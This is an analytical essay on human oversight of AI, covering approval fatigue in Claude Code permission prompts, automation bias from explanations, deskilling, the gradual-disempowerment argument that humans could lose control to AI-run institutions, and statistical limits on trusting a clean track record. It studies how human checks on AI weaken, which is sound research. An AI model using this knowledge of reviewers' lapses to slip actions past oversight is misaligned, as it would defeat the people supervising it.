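Experienced users approve fewer actions in advance but step in more often while the agent is working. That may be a better way to supervise it, or they may interrupt more because they no longer stop mistakes beforehand. Anthropic interprets the pattern as trust growing steadily, but acknowledges that some users may have changed a default setting they never liked. People who distrusted the agent may also have stopped using it long before their 750th session. The number of interruptions doesn't show whether users stepped in at the right moments.

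*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, August 2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of the agent's requests for permission. Anthropic had already described "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve, in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. The 97 per cent is weak evidence of this, because a careful reviewer would approve just as many if nearly all the commands were safe. Users reject 39 per cent of the plans the agent proposes, but a software plan gives them much more to disagree with than a routine command does.

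Better evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. At some point in each session, one request for permission showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. They refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5 per cent of those that came after 50 or more requests.

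This looks much like the decline that Bainbridge described, but the testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so developers might be more careful with their own files. The testers who got through 50 requests may also have been the ones who clicked fastest. Anthropic had an interest in showing that people review requests badly, because it published the figures to explain why it was handing most approvals to an automated check. Even so, developers could catch three times as many of the dangerous commands as the testers did and still miss more than half.

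### When a check is worth its cost

A developer who stops reading every command may be careless, or may have worked out that reading them isn't worth the time. Call the chance that an output is wrong *p*, the chance that a check would catch the error *d*, the loss if the error gets through *L*, and the cost of the check *c*. On average, a check pays when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

Suppose a bank pays £5 to have a clerk check a decision, the clerk catches 80 per cent of errors, and each missed error costs £1,000. If the system is wrong once in 100 decisions, a check saves an average of 0.01 × 0.8 × 1,000 = £8, which is more than it costs. If the system is wrong once in 1,000 decisions, a check saves an average of only 80p, so the bank loses money on it. The bank breaks even when the system is wrong once in 160 decisions.

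By this rule, a clerk who stops checking when the error rate falls from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 is not complacent. But if a missed error costs £100,000, a check still saves £80 on average at the lower rate, so the clerk should keep checking.

By the same rule, asking people to approve everything can be a mistake. The bank may assume that its clerk catches 80 per cent of errors, but after hours of approving sound decisions the clerk may catch no more than Anthropic's testers did. With *d* at 13.6 per cent and one error in 100, a check saves £1.36 but still costs £5 if the clerk spends the same time on it. The bank might do better to have the clerk check a few risky decisions carefully.

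The person who would do the checking often doesn't bear the loss from a mistake. If the network wrongly refuses a loan, the applicant suffers, but the clerk would have to spend ten minutes checking. A clerk who considers only their own time will check too little, and so will a bank that counts only its own losses.

The calculation also depends on knowing *p*, and a bank that has stopped checking will be slow to notice if *p* rises. It can protect itself cheaply by checking a random sample. Checking one in 50 of 10,000 decisions takes 200 checks and costs £1,000, or 10p per decision. While the system errs once in 1,000 decisions, the clerk will probably find nothing. If the rate rises to 1 in 20, the sample will contain about ten errors, and a clerk who catches 80 per cent will find about eight. Without the sample, errors in those 10,000 decisions would cost the bank about £500,000. The 200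 checks are therefore worth making, even though at the usual error rate each check costs more than it can be expected to save.

### Fewer errors, but more of them missed

A better system can make people less careful and still leave them with fewer errors. In this invented example, the new system makes a tenth as many errors as the old one, but people miss 80 per cent of them instead of 20 per cent:

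| | Tasks | Errors made | Share missed | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old system | 1,000 | 100 | 20% | 20 |
| New system | 1,000 | 10 | 80% | 8 |
| New system, used five times as much | 5,000 | 50 | 80% | 40 |

For the same amount of work, 8 errors get through with the new system instead of 20. Even if people stopped checking it altogether, only 10 would get through, so complacency could not cancel out such a large improvement. But it could cancel out a smaller one. If the new system made 40 errors in 1,000 tasks and people missed 80 per cent of them, 32 would get through, compared with 20 when they used the old system and checked it more carefully.

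Growth in use can also outweigh the improvement. If people give the new system more than two and a half times as much work, the total number of missed errors rises above its old level, even though each task is safer than before. At five times as much work, the total doubles to 40. Whether the extra errors matter depends on what would otherwise have happened to the extra 4,000 tasks. If the old system would have done them, it would have missed another 80 errors. If nobody would have done them, the 20 additional errors have to be weighed against whatever good the extra work does.

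The table weights all errors equally, which favors the new system. Engineers improving a system may remove the obvious mistakes first, and the remaining ones could be both harder to notice and more harmful.

### Whether explanations help people catch errors

An explanation can make checking more worthwhile by helping people catch more errors or check faster. It can also make the output more convincing without doing either. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun (2026) warns that an explanation can be readable and persuasive without matching how a model reached its answer. The loan network might refuse an applicant largely because of where they live, while the explanation on the clerk's screen mentions only debt. The clerk would look up the debt, find that it is high, and confirm the refusal.

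Many experiments have found that explanations lead people to rely more on AI, according to a review of earlier work in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2026). More reliance is good only when the AI is right. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites an experiment by Umerenkov and colleagues in which explanations made doctors more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though the explanations contained significant errors. In another experiment, by Jabbour and colleagues, biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and adding visual explanations did not prevent this.

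The form of the explanation seems to matter. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each. Some worked alone. Others saw a diagnosis from GPT-4 with little or no explanation, a list of its five most likely diagnoses with short reasons, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were the most accurate, scoring 12.2 percentage points higher than those who worked alone and 7.2 points higher than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation.

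Radiologists who saw GPT-4's list of possible diagnoses were only about as accurate as those who worked alone. When the first diagnosis on the list was wrong, they accepted it 63 to 80 per cent of the time, compared with 25 to 31 per cent for a wrong diagnosis with no real explanation. Doctors use such lists to keep an open mind, but radiologists may have assumed from this one that GPT-4 had already considered the alternatives.

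Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors find and correct the model's mistakes. Their figures give only limited support for this, because radiologists who saw such reasoning still accepted wrong diagnoses about 30 per cent of the time, roughly as often as those who did not. Part of the benefit may have come from GPT-4 being more accurate when it reasoned step by step (right in 80 per cent of cases) than when it gave only a diagnosis (75 per cent). The advantage remained when the researchers adjusted for the model's accuracy, but not when they looked only at cases where GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format.

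Cited sources can mislead people in a similar way. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 skin doctors answered questions alone, then reconsidered after seeing an AI system's answer and the texts it cited. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. They corrected 110 wrong answers but gave up 23 right ones.

Doctors were more likely to give up a correct answer for the AI's wrong one when they thought a cited text supported the AI. When the doctor had been right and the AI was wrong, doctors kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases where no citation seemed to support the AI, but in only 8 of 23 cases where one did. It was reasonable to give weight to citations, because the AI was right on 92.9 per cent of the questions where most doctors saw support for its answer and on 65.8 per cent of the others. However,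 the comparison of when doctors kept their answers covers only 48 cases, and the doctors judged the support themselves. A plausible wrong answer could have led them both to read the citation generously and to change their minds.

Explanations reduced overreliance in experiments that Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues at Stanford University published in 2023. People had to find the way out of a maze with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. When the maze was hard and the explanation made the answer easy to check, people accepted fewer wrong answers than when they saw the answer alone. They also accepted fewer when they could earn more for being right. The checking rule predicts both results, since a clear explanation makes checking easier and a bonus makes errors more costly. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports a similar pattern in medicine, where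 people defer more to an AI system when its output is harder to verify.

Anyone can check a proposed route through a maze by following it to see whether it hits a wall, but few diagnoses or loan decisions can be checked so directly. In a study of rare blood diseases, *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, biased AI answers removed much of the benefit to doctors, and step-by-step reasoning from the model did not restore it.

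Some general knowledge of how AI works may also help. In an experiment by Chen and colleagues with 604 people, those who had watched a video of less than five minutes presenting language models as machines were less likely to rely on answers that contradicted themselves. This protects people only from errors that are visible in the text. Earlier research that Chen and colleagues cite found that people notice inconsistency much more readily than falsehood.

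Warning people where a system is likely to be wrong may be more useful than explaining its reasons. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a trial from June 2026, 72 doctors diagnosed six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice contained planted errors in three of the cases. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, a color-coded accuracy rating (red, amber or green) from three other language models. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the rest, though they learned nothing about how ChatGPT had reached its advice. The trial can't separate the effect of the ratings from that of the test result, and the rating will stay green whenever the other three models make the same mistake.

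## Can people take the work back after handing it to AI?

Noticing that a system is wrong has limited use if nobody can do the work without it. People can often take work back from a machine, but this gets slower and more expensive the longer they wait, and it may be impossible once everyone who knew how to do the work has left. Researchers have fairly good evidence that people learn less when AI does a task for them, but much weaker evidence that experts who use AI lose skills they already had.

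### How dependence forms

Bainbridge, who explained in 1983 why people are bad at watching machines, also warned that operators who used to run a plant by hand get worse at it after years of only monitoring. This loss of ability through disuse is called deskilling. She pointed out that automated plants were relying on operators who had learned the work by hand, and that the next generation would not have that experience.

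Suppose the bank once employed 40 loan officers, who each decided 250 applications a month. It gives all 10,000 to its network and keeps four officers to review a sample. Their judgement may get worse, because they no longer see how their own decisions turn out. The bank then makes other changes that also make sense at the time. It stops hiring trainees, since it has no simple loans left for them to practise on, drops the interview with each applicant, which the network doesn't use, and lowers its fees to match its lower costs.

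Then a regulator orders the bank to switch the network off. The four remaining officers can decide 1,000 applications a month, a tenth of what comes in. If each experienced officer can train two beginners a year, the bank will have 12 officers after one year, 36 after two and more than its old 40 after three. If only one officer were left, it would take four years to pass 40. If none were left, the bank would have to hire from other banks, which may have bought similar networks and let their own officers go.

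### Colonoscopy without the AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Some clinics use AI that marks suspicious spots on the screen. In randomised trials, the share of examinations in which doctors found at least one adenoma was about 8 percentage points higher with the AI than without it.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined how doctors who had become used to AI help performed without it. Four Polish clinics introduced the AI in late 2021 and then switched it on or off according to the date. In the three months before its introduction, 19 doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations, or 28.4 per cent. In the three months after, they found them in 145 of the 648 examinations they did without AI, or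 22.4 per cent. The fall of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

The study compared two periods, though, and had no group of doctors who never used AI. Poland also suspended its bowel cancer screening programme between the periods, on 1 January 2022, so the clinics took more patients from their waiting lists and the total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The new patients may have differed in ways the records don't show. The doctors may also have hurried, but the study had no data on how long they spent looking.

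Even with the AI switched on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients, a lower rate than before they had any AI. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors' unaided work had got worse, and that earlier trials may therefore have exaggerated the benefit of AI by comparing it with doctors whom it had already made less careful. But fewer of the later patients may have had adenomas, and the study's data can't show which explanation is right.

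About two-thirds of the fall came from the five women among the doctors. They had found adenomas in 37.5 per cent of patients beforehand, an unusually high rate, so part of their decline may have been a return to normal. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed.

Even if AI did cause the fall, these doctors are unlikely to have forgotten what an adenoma looks like. They had 27.6 years of experience on average and still did nearly half of their examinations without AI. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors had become less motivated and less focused when working without AI. If so, the work would be easier to take back, because people can recover their attention faster than they can relearn a skill. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a commentary on a different colonoscopy study, calls that study's results reassuring. Budzyń and colleagues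 ask for randomised trials.

### Programmers learning something new

Beginners may never acquire the skill in the first place. To test this, Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, randomly assigned 52 programmers to work with or without an AI assistant. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs using Trio, a library of ready-made code for programs that do several things at once. None of them had used Trio before, and afterward they all took a quiz on it without AI.

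The programmers with AI scored 50 per cent on average and the others 67 per cent, according to Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The AI group was not significantly faster. The gap in scores was widest on questions about finding errors in code. Shen and Tamkin think this is because the programmers without AI had made more mistakes of their own, typically three compared with one in the AI group, and had to work out what was wrong.

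The average hides large differences in how people used the assistant. From screen recordings, Shen and Tamkin sorted most of the AI group into six patterns:

| How they used the AI | People | Average time | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
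| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed the work over | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it find or check errors again and again | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

Programmers who asked the AI only about concepts learned about as much as those without AI and were nearly as fast as those who had it write everything. Typing the AI's code by hand instead of pasting it made no noticeable difference to their scores.

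These groups are tiny, and people chose their own way of working. Someone who asks good questions may be a better programmer to begin with, so the table doesn't prove that copying their habits would help. The comparison between the two main groups is much more reliable because the researchers assigned people at random, but it covers only about an hour of work with a library the programmers had no particular reason to remember. Anthropic sells coding assistants, so it had no commercial reason to want this result.

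Other research also suggests that how people use AI matters. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), an experiment with logic puzzles, found that people who used AI in place of their own reasoning tended to progress less. In *When the Scaffold Stays On*, Yao (2026) followed 10,419 people on a competitive programming website from 2018 to 2025 and checked who went on to contests that ban AI and supervise entrants in person. The results are consistent with these contests admitting people who use AI alongside practice and excluding those who use it instead. As Yao points out, two programmers can produce the same work with AI but differ in what they have learned. An employer who sees only the finished work would not know which of them could do it without AI.

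### Who can repair AI-written code

People have handed over the most work in software. Before its stock market listing, Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude wrote over 90 per cent of the company's code contributions in September 2026 (LeMagIT, *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude*, 2026). The company's engineers increasingly direct and review this work. The figure doesn't measure how well they understand the code, and an engineer who planned a change and read it closely may understand it well.

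*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) measured how well people understand code they have produced with AI. The 35 participants, who included students and professional developers, wrote one short program themselves and another with a chatbot. The researchers then planted errors in both programs, and in a third that the participants had never seen, and asked the participants to find them without AI.

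Participants found 88.5 per cent of the errors in their own code, 80 per cent in the code they had produced with AI, and 66.9 per cent in the unfamiliar code. They did not test the AI's code any more thoroughly than their own. One described the approach as "tests pass, zap, done. That's a problem for my future self." On average, the chatbot had saved them about ten minutes of programming, and they spent only half a minute longer looking for errors in the result.

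The programs were only one function long, and the participants had produced them earlier in the same session. They found more than half of the errors in their own code by remembering what they had written, an advantage that would shrink over the following months. An engineer who receives thousands of lines of code from an AI agent is more like someone reading unfamiliar code. Oertel and colleagues cite an experiment by Balepur and colleagues in which students who built a website with a coding agent knew much less about their own code than students who used a chatbot.

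Nobody in a large company understands all of its software or needs to. In *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era*, Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues (2026) argue that a programmer's ignorance matters little if a colleague can supply the missing knowledge, but becomes a problem if no colleague can. They reviewed 76 blog posts, articles and other accounts by people who work in software. They use "cognitive debt" to mean the gap between what a team understands about its software and what it needs to understand to do its work. In many of the accounts, this gap grew unnoticed while the code still ran and passed its tests. The review wasn't designed to measure how common the problem is, and people who have noticed it are more likely to write about it.

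Programmers used to learn a system by building it. Margaret-Anne Storey points out in *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (2026) that even someone who writes messy code from scratch ends up with a partial picture of how it works. Reviewing code gives people fewer chances to learn this way, according to *Skills for the future software profession* (2026).

*How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) reports that when people can't understand faulty code, some teams let AI inspect and repair it, then rely on tests to check the repair. This works as long as the AI is available and can find the fault. Six participants in the study by Oertel and colleagues described getting stuck in a loop, pasting error messages into a chatbot and getting back new code that didn't work either. They had used a fairly small model with its reasoning mode switched off, and the best models get stuck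 less often. But a better model also leaves people with fewer faults to learn from, so they may be less prepared for the ones it can't fix.

Long before AI wrote software, programs could outlast the people who understood them. In April 2020, when unemployment claims overwhelmed New Jersey's forty-year-old computer systems, the state's governor appealed for volunteers who knew COBOL, a programming language from 1959. Some people still knew it, and many of them were retired.

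### Fewer computing students

The supply of new programmers in the United States may also be shrinking. ABC News' *AI boom means everyone wants to dabble in computer science* (2026) reports that college enrolment in computer science is declining. Total undergraduate enrolment, by contrast, rose by 0.6 per cent in autumn 2026, according to the National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026).

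AI is an obvious possible cause of the fall in computer science enrolment, and ABC News reports that employers have slowed their hiring of entry-level software developers. But the fall also follows a long boom, which MarketWatch's *Colleges raced to build massive computer-science departments* (2026) describes. MarketWatch reports that the University of Tennessee had 291 computer science undergraduates in 2015, 672 in 2024 and 555 a year later, still nearly twice the 2015 figure. The EDU Ledger's *Fall College Enrollment Holds Steady as Master’s Programs Slide, Clearinghouse Finds* (2026) also mentions the cost of college and new limits on federal loans for graduate students. Nobody has yet worked out how much each of these factors contributed to the decline.

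Many programmers learn mostly at work, so fewer degrees may not mean fewer people who can repair software, and the slowdown in hiring may matter more than the drop in enrolment. A company that hires no junior programmers this year will find it harder to get senior ones in ten years, whatever universities do. Each company saves money by leaving the training to others, much as the banks did with their loan officers.

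### Institutions that stop needing people

People may lose the ability to do the work. Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that they could also lose the power to insist on doing it. Governments and companies have had to take some account of what ordinary people want because they need their cooperation. Workers can strike, taxpayers can resist, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. If AI does most of the work and the fighting, and taxes on its output fund the state, leaders will have less reason to listen to the public.

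On this account, the change can happen without anyone planning it or any AI system rebelling. A company that keeps people in jobs AI can do more cheaply loses customers to competitors that use AI, and a government that restricts AI fears falling behind its rivals. Each loss of influence also makes the next harder to prevent, because people with less economic power find it harder to win laws that would protect them. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in an existential catastrophe, in which humanity permanently loses control of its future.

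If AI makes governments less dependent on their citizens, some oil states may show what could follow. Their rulers depend less on taxing citizens, and political scientists have long argued that this makes them less answerable to the public. The evidence is disputed, and Norway, which had a strong democracy before it found oil, is a well-known exception. By the same reasoning, countries might fare better if they decide who controls AI and who profits from it while governments still need their citizens.

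*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that scenarios like this one assume uninterrupted progress in AI. The assumption has held up well since 2025, but Kulveit and colleagues describe a change in whole societies, which might take much longer. People would also have time to react to a gradual change. A group can keep a great deal of political influence after it stops working, as pensioners do by voting. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that pensioners live in societies that still depend on other people's work, so the example doesn't show what would happen if nobody's work were needed.

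The argument is best read as describing a pressure, because there is no direct evidence yet of how strong that pressure would be. But part of it is already visible on a small scale. Once a bank has let its loan officers go, they can no longer threaten to quit when they think it is lending unfairly.

### The dispute of November 2026

In autumn 2026, leaders of AI companies began to argue in public about how much people should hand over. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told an audience at Harvard in October that the industry had reached a "silent consensus" that machines will replace people as the driving force of society. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he said people in the industry hold this view because they think the outcome is inevitable, not because they think it is good. He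 published the lecture in November as *The Silent Consensus*. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes one such person, an employee of a large AI company who didn't want AI to rule humanity but saw no alternative once superintelligence exists.

On 25 November, Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees think people should hand over authority to AI in many cases, provided it is safe. Her sources were unnamed. She also quoted past remarks by Amodei, including one from February that society will want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". Proponents compare this to self-driving cars, saying people should drive far less once statistics show that the cars are safer than human drivers. Meta's head of AI, Alexandr Wang, rejected any "handover" of society to AI, and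 OpenAI's Sam Altman said he wanted people to keep control of the future.

Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted to surrender human free will, and that AI should answer to democratic processes, according to Castro's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026). He distinguished governing, which he would not hand to AI, from tasks such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software from start to finish. Ya Libnan's *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI* (2026) reports that he thinks giving AI more freedom in such tasks is clearly desirable in many cases. He also said it may make sense to slow or stop some uses. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026) notes that he did not address his earlier remarks. His critics lead rival companies.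 Mills writes that some AI leaders privately fear that talk of handing over decisions is feeding a public backlash.

Amodei's distinction is reasonable, and most people already accept it for autopilots, but dependence can blur it. A government might hand over its software, then its tax assessments, then the forecasts behind its budget, and call each one a task. Ministers would keep the legal right to overrule the AI at every step, but they could use it only if somebody could still do the work another way, or at least tell when the AI was wrong. The comparison with self-driving cars also includes only the crashes avoided while the system works, and leaves out what would happen if the cars stopped working in a country where few people could still drive.

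### Which skills people would miss

People have lost plenty of skills without regretting it. Few engineers can use a slide rule, and few drivers can shoe a horse. Calculators rarely give wrong answers, it is obvious when one stops working, and there is usually another nearby. Anyone who needed to use a slide rule could learn how from a book in an afternoon.

Some skills are worth keeping even though people rarely use them. The US Naval Academy dropped lessons in navigating by the stars but brought them back in 2015 because an enemy might jam or hack satellite navigation. It could do so because sextants, almanacs and people able to teach the subject were still around. The Navy also had time to prepare before a failure happened.

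In June 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France flight 447 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot switched off. The pilots pulled the nose up until the wings lost lift and did not recognise what was happening. About four minutes after the autopilot switched off, the aircraft crashed into the sea with 228 people on board. French investigators found that the pilots had never trained to fly by hand at high altitude in such conditions. In 2013 the American aviation authority urged airlines to have pilots fly manually more often.

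When a failure leaves only minutes to respond, the people on duty need to have the whole skill and to have practised it recently. If there are months, an organisation can manage with a few experts who can teach and records that people can read. Keeping those experts is a kind of insurance. Suppose a bank uses an AI system for lending, and a long failure of the system would cost the bank £20 million and has a 1 in 20 chance of happening in any year. The average cost is £1 million a year, so spending £500,000 a year to keep ten loan officers in practice would be worthwhile if they could prevent more than half of the damage. The case for this spending is weaker if other banks could take over the lending, and stronger if every bank uses the same system and they all fail together.

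People also need some skills even to notice that a system has failed. Shen and Tamkin argue that programmers who supervise AI need to be able to find errors, read code and understand the ideas behind it, and that remembering the exact wording of commands matters less. Likewise, a loan officer needs to be able to judge an application independently in order to check the network's score, but doesn't need to be able to recalculate it.

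People who know they will need a skill can sometimes keep it while using the machine. Oertel and colleagues describe memory experiments by Grinschgl and colleagues in which people who relied on an external aid did worse on a surprise test. When people had to use the aid but knew the test was coming, the harm almost disappeared. The Polish clinics switched the AI off on certain days, and others could adapt this arrangement. A clinic that did this one day in ten would lose some of the benefit of AI, but its doctors would stay in practice, and their results on those days would show whether they were getting worse.

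## How much does a good track record prove?

People who cannot follow how an AI system works usually judge it by its track record, meaning its successes and failures in tests and in use. If a bank has checked thousands of its AI system's lending decisions and found no serious mistake, it has some reason to trust the next one. Statisticians can calculate how strong that reason is. A few thousand checked cases can support a modest claim about reliability, but a very strong claim requires more cases than anyone can collect. The calculation also rests on assumptions that often don't hold for AI systems.

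### From clean trials to a failure rate

Suppose the network has a fixed chance *p* of making a serious error on any application. It gets through one application without an error with probability 1 − *p*, and through *n* applications with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, provided the errors are independent. The larger *p* is, the less likely a clean run becomes. Statisticians usually set the limit at the value of *p* for which a clean run would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

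(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

This is called the rule of three. After 3,000 trials without an error, the bank can claim with 95 per cent confidence that its network errs less than once in 1,000 applications. If the true rate were exactly 1 in 1,000, a run of 3,000 would still have no errors about one time in 20, by luck. The 95 per cent is how often the method gives a correct limit, not the chance that this network's error rate is below the limit, which also depends on what the bank knew beforehand.

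Stronger claims need proportionally longer runs. At 10,000 applications a month, the bank would need:

| Claim about the error rate | Clean trials needed | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 100 | 300 | 1 day |
| Below 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 9 days |
| Below 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 2½ years |
| Below 1 in a million | 3 million | 25 years |

A single error raises the limit to about 4.7 ÷ *n*, so a bank that finds one mistake in 3,000 applications can claim only that the error rate is below 1 in 630.

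For small overdrafts that may be good enough, and testing on past records can shorten the wait. The stronger claims matter when an error could kill people or when a system is very widely used. If ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users each asked one question a week, and one answer in a million seriously harmed someone, ChatGPT would harm 1,200 people a week.

### The limits of testing

Aircraft designers aim for less than one catastrophic failure of a critical system in a billion flying hours. In 1993 two pairs of researchers argued that testing alone cannot show that software is this reliable.

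Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA pointed out how long the tests would take. By the rule of three, engineers would need about three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one computer. Running 10,000 computers at once would cut that to 34 years, but the engineers would have to start again whenever they changed the program.

Butler and Finelli also considered a shortcut in which several teams write the same program separately and the versions vote on each output. If two versions fail independently, each once in 1,000 cases, they fail together once in a million. But in an experiment that John Knight and Nancy Leveson published in 1986, 27 separately written versions of one program failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have by chance. Engineers therefore have to measure how often the versions fail together, which takes as many trials as testing one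 very reliable program. A bank that uses a second AI model to check its first has the same problem, especially if both were trained on similar data.

Littlewood and Strigini, in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, considered what a clean record says about the future. If people know nothing else about a program that has run *n* times without failing, the chance that it will run another *m* times without failing is roughly

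*n* ÷ (*n* + *m*)

An AI system that has run without failure has about an even chance of completing the same number of runs again without one. To be 99 per cent confident that the next 1,000 runs will be clean, its users would need to have seen about 99,000 clean runs.

Littlewood and Strigini also looked at other kinds of evidence, including the fall in failures as programmers fix faults, models of how a system's parts work together, and good engineering practice. They concluded that combining these would support stronger claims than testing alone, but not claims of ultra-high reliability for complex software.

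Fixing faults brings diminishing returns because some faults almost never cause a failure. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) cites a study of nine large IBM products in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure only once in roughly 5,000 years of use. Removing a hundred of these would prevent one failure every 50 years, a tenth as many as removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years. The number of repaired bugs is therefore a poor measure of how reliable the software has become.

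Engineers have broadly accepted these limits. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, highly recommends statistical testing at its most demanding level but notes that very high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way.

Small programs are an exception. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014) estimates that a modest 32-core computer could try every possible input within 24 hours if the software takes only three 8-bit whole numbers and three yes-or-no settings, which give about 134 million combinations. The bank's network takes 200 inputs. Even if each could have only two values, there would be more than 10⁶⁰ combinations, so the bank can test only a tiny fraction of them.

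### What the calculation assumes

The rule of three gives a valid limit only if:

- the trials are the same kinds of cases, in the same proportions, as the system will meet in use;
- one error does not make another more likely;
- the system stays the same;
- somebody recognises every error;
- the system behaves the same way in tests as in use.

Older software can break these assumptions too. Zhao argues that chatbots and similar services are harder to assess because many of the difficulties arise at once. People use them for different things, earlier turns in a conversation affect later ones, and judges may disagree about whether an answer is acceptable.

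The mix of cases alone can greatly change the error rate. Suppose the network makes a serious error on 1 in 10,000 applicants with a salary, but on 1 in 50 who are self-employed. It would then make serious errors on about 3 in 10,000 applications at a branch where 1 per cent of applicants are self-employed, and on about 81 in 10,000 at a branch where 40 per cent are. If the second branch relied on the first one's record, it would greatly underestimate its own error rate, even though both use the same network. Zhao therefore wants claims about reliability to specify whose use they cover.

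Similar tests also provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones. A tester might take 100 applications and reword each one 20 times. If the model treats all the versions of an application alike, the 2,000 trials provide only as much evidence as 100, and a run with no failures supports a failure rate below 3 per cent rather than below 0.15 per cent.

Distribution shift is a change that makes the cases a system handles in use differ from those its makers trained or tested it on. Hospitals have encountered it with a model that warns doctors when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic Systems, a large American supplier of medical software, sold the model to hundreds of hospitals. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan reported that, among 27,697 of their own patients, the model missed 67 per cent of sepsis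 cases, even though it raised an alert in 18 per cent of all hospital stays.

The model gave a patient with sepsis a higher score than a patient without it 63 per cent of the time, compared with the 76 to 83 per cent the company had reported. Some of the gap may be due to different definitions of sepsis, which would also be a reason not to assume that an accuracy figure from one hospital applies at another. Wong and colleagues found the problem by testing the model locally, without needing to know how it worked.

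### Accurate for the wrong reason

Local testing would not have exposed the fault in a model that Rich Caruana and colleagues described in 2015. In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that doctors could admit those at high risk and treat the rest at home. A neural network was the most accurate. Another program, which learned readable rules from the same data, produced the rule that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying.

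The rule described the records correctly, but it would alarm any doctor, because asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. Hospitals had usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. A hospital that used the prediction to send them home would have deprived them of the care that had kept their death rate low.

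More testing of the same kind would not help, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose 5 per cent of asthma patients die when they get intensive care and 15 per cent die when they don't. The model predicts 5 per cent, and in the records of another 10,000 asthma patients, all of whom got intensive care, about 5 per cent died. The model would also pass a test on a million such patients. Its error would appear only after doctors had begun acting on its predictions.

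The researchers rejected the neural network in favor of a simpler, less accurate model that doctors could read. They could have corrected the network's predictions for asthma, but they worried it had learned other misleading patterns that nobody had noticed.

The case is a good argument for understanding models, but a readable rule wasn't enough to find the flaw. Someone also had to know that asthma is dangerous and work out why the records seemed to show the opposite. If the rule had concerned an obscure blood test, doctors might have accepted it. Caruana and colleagues later built a model for the same task that was about as accurate as the best opaque methods but let doctors read and edit the effect of each factor.

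Models can also rely on irrelevant details in the data. In 2018 John Zech and colleagues studied networks trained to find pneumonia in chest X-rays. Such networks could also identify, almost perfectly, which hospital system a scan came from. This can raise a network's score when one hospital has far more pneumonia than another, but it has nothing to do with a patient's lungs. A network trained on scans from two hospital systems did well on new scans from those two but noticeably worse on scans from a third.

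### Errors that nobody notices

A record can be clean because the system made no errors or because people missed them. If a check catches a share *d* of errors, the rule of three becomes

*p* ≈ 3 ÷ (*d* × *n*)

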